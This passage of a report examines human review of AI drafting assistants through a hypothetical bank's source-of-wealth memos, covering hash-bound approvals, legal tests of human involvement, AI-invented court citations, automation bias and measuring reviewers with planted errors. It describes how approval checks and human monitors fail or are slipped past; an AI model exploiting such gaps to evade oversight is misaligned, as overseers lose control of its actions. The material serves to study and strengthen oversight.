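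Finally, the approval must apply only to the version the reviewer saw. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a way to do this for agents that manage computer systems. The software suspends the proposed action and shows a reviewer its exact details, who requested it, why, and what it would change. It ties the approval to a hash of the action, a short code computed from the content. If the content changes, the code no longer matches and the approval is void. The approval also expires, so nobody can reuse it later. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well the design works, but the matching step is standard cryptography.

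For a memo, the hash should cover the text and the list of source documents. If the client uploads another bank statement after the approval, the reviewer has to look again. Correcting a typing error also voids the approval, but the bank can reduce the extra work by showing the reviewer only what changed. Formatting changes should void the approval too, because Deloitte's invented references probably came from a formatting step.

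Standing approvals are more convenient but weaker, as Tencent's CodeBuddy shows. A developer can permanently approve a type of command, such as one that downloads documentation from a certain address. A later command might start the same way but also write an unexpected file. CodeBuddy tries to detect this and ask again, but the protection fails if it misses the change. An approval tied to a hash does not rely on detecting suspicious behavior, because any change to what was approved voids it.

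### Silence and unreachable reviewers

Some approval systems treat a request as approved if nobody objects within a set time, such as two days. This keeps work moving, but it also means that more requests are approved when fewer reviewers are available. If nobody reviewed memos during a holiday week, all of them would be approved, and the records would show a high approval rate. Someone could also get a weak memo past compliance by submitting it that week.

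A reviewer's silence is not evidence that they read the memo. They may be ill, or the notification may have gone to an old address. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts something new that the organisation has no approval policy for.

Refusal by default does little harm when the client is new, because the account stays closed until somebody reads the memo. It works less well for an existing client whose wealth has come into doubt, because her account stays open and money may keep moving while the memo waits. The bank should decide in advance what happens if nobody has answered by the deadline. For example, the case could go to a named deputy and then to the head of compliance, but the lack of an answer still doesn't count as approval.

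### SCHUFA and the claim that a tool only advises

Companies often describe their AI systems as advisory because a person makes the final decision. A European case tested this claim for a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the result to banks. A woman called OQ in the court papers was refused a loan and asked SCHUFA to tell her more about the data behind her score and to erase some of it. SCHUFA replied that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

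The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), no one disputed that credit decisions are the kind Article 22 covers or that software produces SCHUFA's scores automatically. The difficult question was whether a score counts as a decision.

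The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a calculation. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They held that producing the score was itself a decision that significantly affected the applicant, because the score played a determining role in what the bank did.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's position partly because it would have left a gap in the law, where an applicant had a right to an explanation but could not get one. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank would have to explain its decision but couldn't, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

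The CJEU's ruling only interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. It was also based on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behaved, and it did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong enough. The judges were worried about a gap that arises when one company makes the score and another uses it, whereas a bank that runs its own assistant has all the information in one place.

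That bank would still be unwise to rely on the word "advisory". Suppose the memo assistant ends each draft by concluding whether the client's wealth is plausible, and compliance rejects nearly every client whose wealth is labelled implausible without further work. The reviewers are then doing what the German banks did with low scores.

However, a high rate of agreement with the assistant does not prove this. If 5% of the drafts are flawed, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of them. The reviewers in the running example, who catch 60% of the flawed drafts, approve 97%, assuming they never reject a sound one. A reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. To tell these reviewers apart, the bank needs to know what they looked at and whether they would have noticed a wrong conclusion. Finding that out requires experiments with planted errors.

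Advice can also determine an outcome by controlling which cases people look at. X0PA's customers keep recruiters in charge of shortlisting, with matching scores and reasons to help them. But if a recruiter receives 400 applications and opens only the 20 with the highest scores, she excludes the other 380 people by score alone, without judging their applications herself.

### Legal tests of human involvement

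Many rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person is properly involved in the decision. Three sets of rules define proper involvement differently.

| Rules | Decisions covered | What the person must do | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | The Article gives no definition; regulators' guidelines require authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all the relevant data | Prohibited unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent |
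| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Have "meaningful" involvement, which depends partly on how far the decision rests on profiling | Mostly allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data such as health records |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Those about financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Allowed with notice, a right to an explanation and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

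The CJEU treats Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, as a prohibition in principle, so the person affected does not have to object first. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision, that person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. By contrast, UK rules in force since February 2026 generally let companies automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and challenge the result, and provide a human to intervene. California's rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

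A compliance officer who approves a draft after reading it for four minutes, without opening any of the client's documents, fails California's test because she has not analysed other relevant information. She also falls short of the European guidelines, which warn companies against token involvement. She would probably fail in the UK too, though "meaningful" is more open to interpretation. An hour and all the documents would not help if only her boss could reject a client.

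California's test is the easiest to use as a checklist, and it matches most of the conditions for a valid sign-off. None of the three sets a minimum review time or limits approval to one version. The Californian rules will apply to banks less often than the table suggests, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

The rules can also lead to different results for the same process. Suppose a loan officer studies each application carefully but nearly always refuses applicants with a low score from an outside agency. California's rules don't cover the decision because she is involved in it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency's score may still be an automated decision because she relies on it so heavily. California's test considers only the person at the end of the process, which makes it simpler to check but leaves out how much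 the tool's output has already determined the result.

### Preparatory tasks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, including recruitment and assessing whether people are creditworthy. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also do at least one of the following:

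- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment that the list covers.

Preparatory tasks include indexing files, searching them and translating documents. A drafting assistant seems to fit if it doesn't profile people, because its memo prepares an assessment that somebody else makes. The exemption doesn't cover a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things about people such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

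This makes the Act more consistent with SCHUFA than the word "preparatory" suggests. A credit score is profiling, so its maker cannot claim the exemption by arguing that a bank makes the final decision.

A source-of-wealth memo written only to prevent money laundering is probably not on the list. If the bank also used the memos to decide whom to lend to, the assistant could fall under the creditworthiness category, and the bank would have to examine in detail what the assistant does. Finding and translating payslips is preparatory, but comparing a client's claimed income with salary benchmarks to judge whether it is plausible looks much more like evaluating her economic situation. A company that sells a listed system as exempt must document its reasons before putting it on the market.

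If a system remains high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which few laws mention. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

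Article 14 is mainly about design, but good design doesn't ensure that anyone reads what is on the screen. Article 26 therefore requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. That support presumably includes time, but the Act doesn't specify how much.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An EU bank that automates decisions about people today still has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

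### When a clinician can review the basis

US medical device law has a more detailed test of whether a professional can check a recommendation. Software that advises doctors is generally exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally use, and must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

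The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the last criterion by stating the software's purpose and intended patients, explaining in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, and describing the data and studies behind it. The software should also show the patient information it used and point out anything missing or unexpected. A warning that a kidney test is missing, for example, gives the doctor something specific to check.

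The FDA also considers a clinician facing a time-critical decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software for such decisions therefore does not qualify for the exemption, however much explanation it displays. This is a legal version of the time condition for sign-off, and it is stricter than anything in the three tests for automated decisions.

The revision was more lenient about single recommendations. The 2022 version treated software as a regulated device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible, since adding inappropriate options to the list wouldn't help the doctor. But a doctor who sees only one option has less reason to think of others, so it becomes more important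 that the doctor can check the basis for the recommendation.

The FDA's test is whether the software lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations, but doctors can still accept them without doing so. A bank could apply the same requirements to its memo screen, particularly the notice about missing information, but it would have to check separately whether reviewers use what the screen shows them.

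### Court filings with invented citations

Courts have relied on signatures as a form of sign-off since long before AI existed. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. She is named, legally trained and free not to sign, and the court can punish her if the certification is false. If a clear personal duty were enough to make people check AI drafts, invented citations should be rare in court.

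Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches data analysis to lawyers in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes cases in which the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total therefore excludes invented citations that nobody noticed.

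The database also includes people who represented themselves, so its total is not a count of dishonest lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October, when it held 1,492 US cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Many of those representing themselves may not have known what their signature certified. Lawyers don't have that excuse, and their cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

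*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of British cases reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Soon afterwards, it emerged that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a precedent that did not exist. According to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer in an internet search, so a person can evidently use a drafting assistant without having decided to.

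### One signature in Delaware

A signature can meet most of the conditions for a valid sign-off and still fail. In January 2026, for example, a lawyer in Delaware filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. The other side pointed out invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day he admitted that he had not verified the citations, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version. It removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

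In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Judge Will (2026) wrote that the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is "nondelegable". A lawyer cannot satisfy it by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program. She ordered a lawyer in the case and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them.

The lawyer knew about the risk. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output since July 2025, and over 200 employees had completed its training. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself or rechecking the citations after their review. In November the judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. According to Brinsa, she did not sanction the firm, because she considered its safeguards exceptional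 circumstances.

He was a named person with the authority and knowledge to refuse. But he did not look at the sources, or know whether the version he signed was the one his colleagues had checked. The signature recorded who was responsible but did not show that those two conditions were unmet.

Brinsa also describes a US government lawyer whose filing contained invented quotations. He told the court he had filed a draft by mistake and did not disclose that he had used AI. Justice Department investigators found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour. An approval tied to one exact version would have made his explanation easy to check.

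### Why the duty has not been enough

Penalties vary so much that a lawyer could not predict her own. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge, declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, but warned him about doing it again. At the severe end, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered his use of AI. Another lawyer lost the right to represent his clients in the case and had to pay costs of up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

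Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill found that courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, or about 20%. Where there was a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, although these figures mix penalties with the other side's legal fees. Checking every citation in every brief for a year could easily take more than $3,000 of a busy lawyer's time, and she may never be caught if she skips the checks.

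Several courts have written that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been open about the mistake. The threat of sanctions therefore gives lawyers a good reason to admit a mistake after filing, but it does little to make them look up the cited cases beforehand.

Time pressure explains some failures. In another Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A lawyer who has no time to read a filing has no basis for signing it, so he should have refused, though the judge's leniency is understandable.

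Scientific authors are also responsible for what they publish, but invented citations still appear in their papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

This doesn't prove that the duty is useless, since nobody knows how many lawyers check their citations because of it, or how many filings involve AI. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered, and it has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, the number fell mainly because drafts contained fewer errors, and lawyers may be checking them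 no more carefully than before.

The fall may also overstate the improvement, because an opponent or a judge is less likely to notice when a filing misdescribes a real case, as the Delaware brief did, than when it cites an invented one.

Some courts have responded by asking for more explicit promises. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The federal Fifth Circuit appeals court considered an AI certification rule but decided against it. Such a rule may alert people who did not know about the problem, but for lawyers it mostly repeats what their signature already certifies. An automatic check against a legal database would stop invented cases no matter who signed the filing, but it would not stop misdescriptions like those in the Delaware brief.

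## How often human reviewers catch the assistant's errors

The running example assumes that reviewers catch 60% of flawed drafts. That figure is invented, and doctors did considerably worse in the experiment most like memo review. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and let them edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Each flawed draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

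If the hypothetical bank's reviewers did no better, they would stop about 17 of the 50 flawed drafts each month and pass 33. The doctors were in a simulation, so they may have been less careful than with real patients. But their task was easier, because a reply to a patient is much shorter than a memo and more than one in five of their drafts was flawed, compared with one in 20 at the bank.

### Automation bias

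The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons for automation bias: people overlook signs of an error, or they believe the system's judgement is better than their own. Suppose a draft memo gives the wrong sale price for a client's company. One reviewer never opens the sale contract. Another opens it, sees a different price and assumes the assistant took the figure from a later document. Links to the sources might help the first reviewer but not the second, who has already seen the evidence.

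The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably.

Researchers use the related term "complacency" for monitoring a machine too rarely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices do this, and are more likely to when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment it cites, people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. So a reviewer who knows that an assistant makes many mistakes may still check its draft less well than she would her own work.

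### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Someone who rarely finds anything gets used to answering "nothing there" and may answer before finishing the search.

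Training does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than when reading this set.

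*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. They knew the percentage in advance, so the misses were not due to underestimating how common cancerous cells were.

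All of these experiments used images. Comparing a memo with a contract is slower and more deliberate than examining an image, so the effect may be weaker for memos. But errors at the bank are half as common as cancerous cells were in the student experiment, and the bank wants to make them even rarer.

### How a better assistant can make errors harder to catch

Automation bias and the prevalence effect both get worse as an assistant improves. Reviewers trust it more and encounter fewer errors, so they may catch a smaller share of those that remain. The table uses invented figures to show what this could mean for 1,000 memos.

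| Error rate in drafts | Share that reviewers catch | Flawed drafts | Flawed memos passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 3% | 60% | 30 | 12 |
| 3% | 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 7 |

If the error rate falls from 5% to 3% and reviewers catch the same share of errors as before, the number of flawed memos they pass falls from 20 to 12. If their catch rate halves, they pass 21, and the more accurate assistant has brought no benefit. A large enough improvement would still help, because at an error rate of 1% the bank would pass at most ten flawed memos even if its reviewers caught none.

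Checking less can also be a sensible response to a better assistant. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs every minute of checking against the cost of a missed error. (The title refers to an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.)

In the model, a share q of drafts is flawed, and finding the flaw takes κ minutes on average. After V minutes of checking, the chance that a reviewer has not yet found an existing flaw is e^(−V/κ). A flaw costs R minutes to repair if she finds it and c minutes to deal with later if she does not. One more minute of checking is therefore worth

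q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ

The first two terms give the chance that the draft still has an undetected flaw. Dividing by κ gives the chance of finding it in the next minute, and c − R is what finding it saves. She should stop when another minute of checking saves only a minute, which happens when

q × e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side is the share of drafts that leave her desk with a flaw, and the right side does not contain q. If the assistant improves, she therefore spends less time checking and lets through the same share of flawed drafts. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so that share is about 0.85%. It falls only when the assistant's error rate drops below that level, at which point checking is no longer worth her time.

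The formula can also show how much reviewers appear to care about errors. At the hypothetical bank, 2% of memos pass review with a material error. If finding one takes 30 minutes on average (another invented figure), the reviewers are acting as if missing an error would lose the bank only about 25 hours more than repairing it. Missing a money launderer could do far more harm than that, so they should check for longer.

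Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people, and human reviewers don't calculate like this. When he told the AI reviewer that the drafting system made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon (2025) showing that employers can find it harder to reward careful checking as AI becomes more reliable. If only one memo in 100 is flawed, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything will have nearly identical records for months.

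### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

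Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss there was about 28 points.

The trial is good evidence that training and freedom to ignore the advice do not fully protect doctors. It does not show how much worse they did than they would have done alone, because the comparison group received good advice rather than none. Some of the 14-point difference may reflect how much the good advice helped the comparison group.

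*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people's accuracy with and without AI help, although not for doctors. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 5.3 points higher than without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong advice did not measurably reduce their accuracy, so the harm it does depends on the task and on how the system presents its advice.

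### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

Rejecting more of a system's advice does not necessarily help either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

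Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI reversed it into discrimination against women. Human oversight did not prevent the generic AI from influencing who got the job or the loan.

However, participants often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

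In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

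### Why mammography went better

The best evidence for people working with AI comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so finding more cancers did not lead to more false alarms.

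An earlier laboratory experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, seems to contradict this. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

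Both results can be true. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong to see how radiologists would respond to bad advice. The Swedish trial measured how many cancers radiologists and the AI found together, including all the cases in which the AI was right. Radiologists may follow wrong suggestions too readily and still find more cancers overall if wrong suggestions are uncommon.

Screening suits AI better than memo review does. The readers are specialists who look at one kind of image and answer one main question, whereas a memo can be wrong in any of its claims or leave out something important. Outcomes also become known in screening. The trial followed women for cancers diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of the last one, so researchers could count what the radiologists had missed. A bank, by contrast, may never find out that a memo gave the wrong source for a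 client's money.

The AI's role was different too. It marked suspicious areas and sorted scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, but a radiologist still looked at every original image. A memo reviewer, by contrast, may see the draft first and only a few of the client's documents afterwards. The closest equivalent at the bank would be a tool that highlights passages in the documents while the reviewer reads them.

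Human review of written drafts can also work. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were easier to catch because they were extremely common, and a clinician who was present at a consultation can compare the note with her own memory of it.

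### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because an agency can point to the reviewer to justify using a tool that would be unacceptable by itself. When the tool causes harm, the blame may fall on the reviewer instead of on the people who chose or built it. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both before the agency adopts the tool.

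Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But the same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It argues that the law should require tests of human oversight. Walter (2023) recommends using human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the specific case. Both positions are close to Green's proposal.

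The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, agrees that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to avoid accountability, but it thinks oversight can be effective if organisations structure it carefully and account for human limitations. Reviewers also do more than catch errors. For example, a client whose wealth looks suspicious can explain herself to a person, which has some value even if that person is poor at catching errors.

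A requirement for proof is also hard to meet when nobody knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people can disagree about what a fair hiring decision would be, which makes it hard to prove that an AI wrongly influenced one. The bank has this problem when judging whether a fortune is plausible, but not when checking whether a contract says $2 million or $5 million.

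Green wrote about governments, but his argument also applies to a bank that accepts a 5% error rate because a person checks every memo. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many of the errors the reviewer catches. If the bank would not use the assistant when reviewers catch only a third of its errors, it needs to measure their catch rate before relying on them.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

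IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and warns that a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. If reviewers never reject a sound draft,

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught

The same override rate can therefore come from very different reviewers:

| Error rate in drafts | Share that reviewers catch | Override rate | Flawed memos passed per 1,000 |
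|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 70 |

A fall in the rate from 3% to 2% is equally ambiguous, because the assistant may have improved or the reviewers may have grown tired. A high rate does not guarantee quality, as the hiring experiment showed. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used a model that was 90% accurate to help them judge whether statements were deceptive. They overrode it often enough to reduce their own accuracy to 76%. Many overrides at a bank will also change only the wording, so reviewers should record whether they corrected an error or just the style.

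IMDA also suggests watching for short response times and for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. Both are good reasons to look more closely at a reviewer's work, but neither shows whether the work is bad. A reviewer who rejects twice as many memos as anyone else may be the best in the team. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, found no single behaviour that consistently indicated effective or ineffective oversight. Participants described prompting an AI and approving its actions without thinking about the content.

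Planting errors resolves the ambiguity because the bank knows how many there are. Suppose it adds 50 drafts with deliberate errors to the reviewers' normal work over five months. If the reviewers catch 30, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%.

The bank can then estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. If they reject 30 genuine drafts a month and catch 60% of errors, there are about 30 / 0.6 = 50 flawed drafts a month, and reviewers pass 20 of them. Across the interval for the catch rate, the number they pass ranges from 11 to 35. The estimate is imprecise, but the bank could not tell from the override rate alone whether reviewers had passed 20 flawed drafts or none.

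The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, the test will overstate how often the bank's reviewers catch real errors. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and notes in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that nobody knows how their distribution compares with that of errors in real papers. The bank can copy the kinds of error it found when it tested the assistant, including omissions.

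Ten planted drafts a month among 1,000 genuine ones would barely change how common errors are, so their frequency alone probably wouldn't make reviewers much more alert. The bank should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when. The software must withdraw every planted draft after the review, whatever the reviewer decided, so that no false memo reaches a client's file.

### Comparing ways to improve review

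The table compares six remedies. The minutes behind the time estimates are invented, apart from the 45-minute review used earlier.

| Remedy | Evidence on accuracy | Extra time for 1,000 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the draft | Reduced over-reliance in experiments | 167 hours, at 10 minutes each |
| Show sources or assumptions beside the draft | No clear gain from one such display | None, and may save time |
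| Practise on sets with many planted errors | Fewer misses but more false alarms | 10 hours, at two hours for each of five reviewers |
| Add a second human reader | Mixed | 750 hours, at 45 minutes each |
| Show a rating from other AI models | Better diagnoses in one trial | A few seconds each |
| Limit the volume of reviews | Mostly companies' experience | None, but needs more staff or a slower service |

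*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, reduced over-reliance on AI, though users rated it less favourably than easier designs. A bank reviewer cannot write the whole memo first, but she could spend ten minutes with the client's documents and list the main sources of wealth. This should especially help her catch omissions, because she would already expect the draft to mention the brother's loan. In total, this step would take slightly more than one month of a full-time reviewer's work.

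**Sources beside claims.** *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants who saw the usual list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Links from a memo's claims to its sources are a different design and may do better. Lijo's model predicts that making errors quicker to find reduces both the errors and the total time, but this remains a prediction. The bank should still add the links, because they save time, and use planted errors to test whether they also help reviewers catch more.

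Planting errors in normal work is a good way to measure how many errors reviewers catch, but a weak way to help them catch more. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. People often miss targets that are rare, an effect that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls "particularly stubborn". *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find such targets. Forcing them to slow down did not work, and neither did having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

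Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off in a field experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that users had to label, which were mixed with other images that came with immediate feedback. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancers in the rest but raised more false alarms. At the bank, a false alarm means sending back a sound memo, which annoys a client but is usually cheaper than accepting a false one.

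If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The second reviewer would find 12 of the 20 flawed memos that the first one passed. At 750 hours a month, the second reviewer would spend more than 62 hours reading for each additional flawed memo caught.

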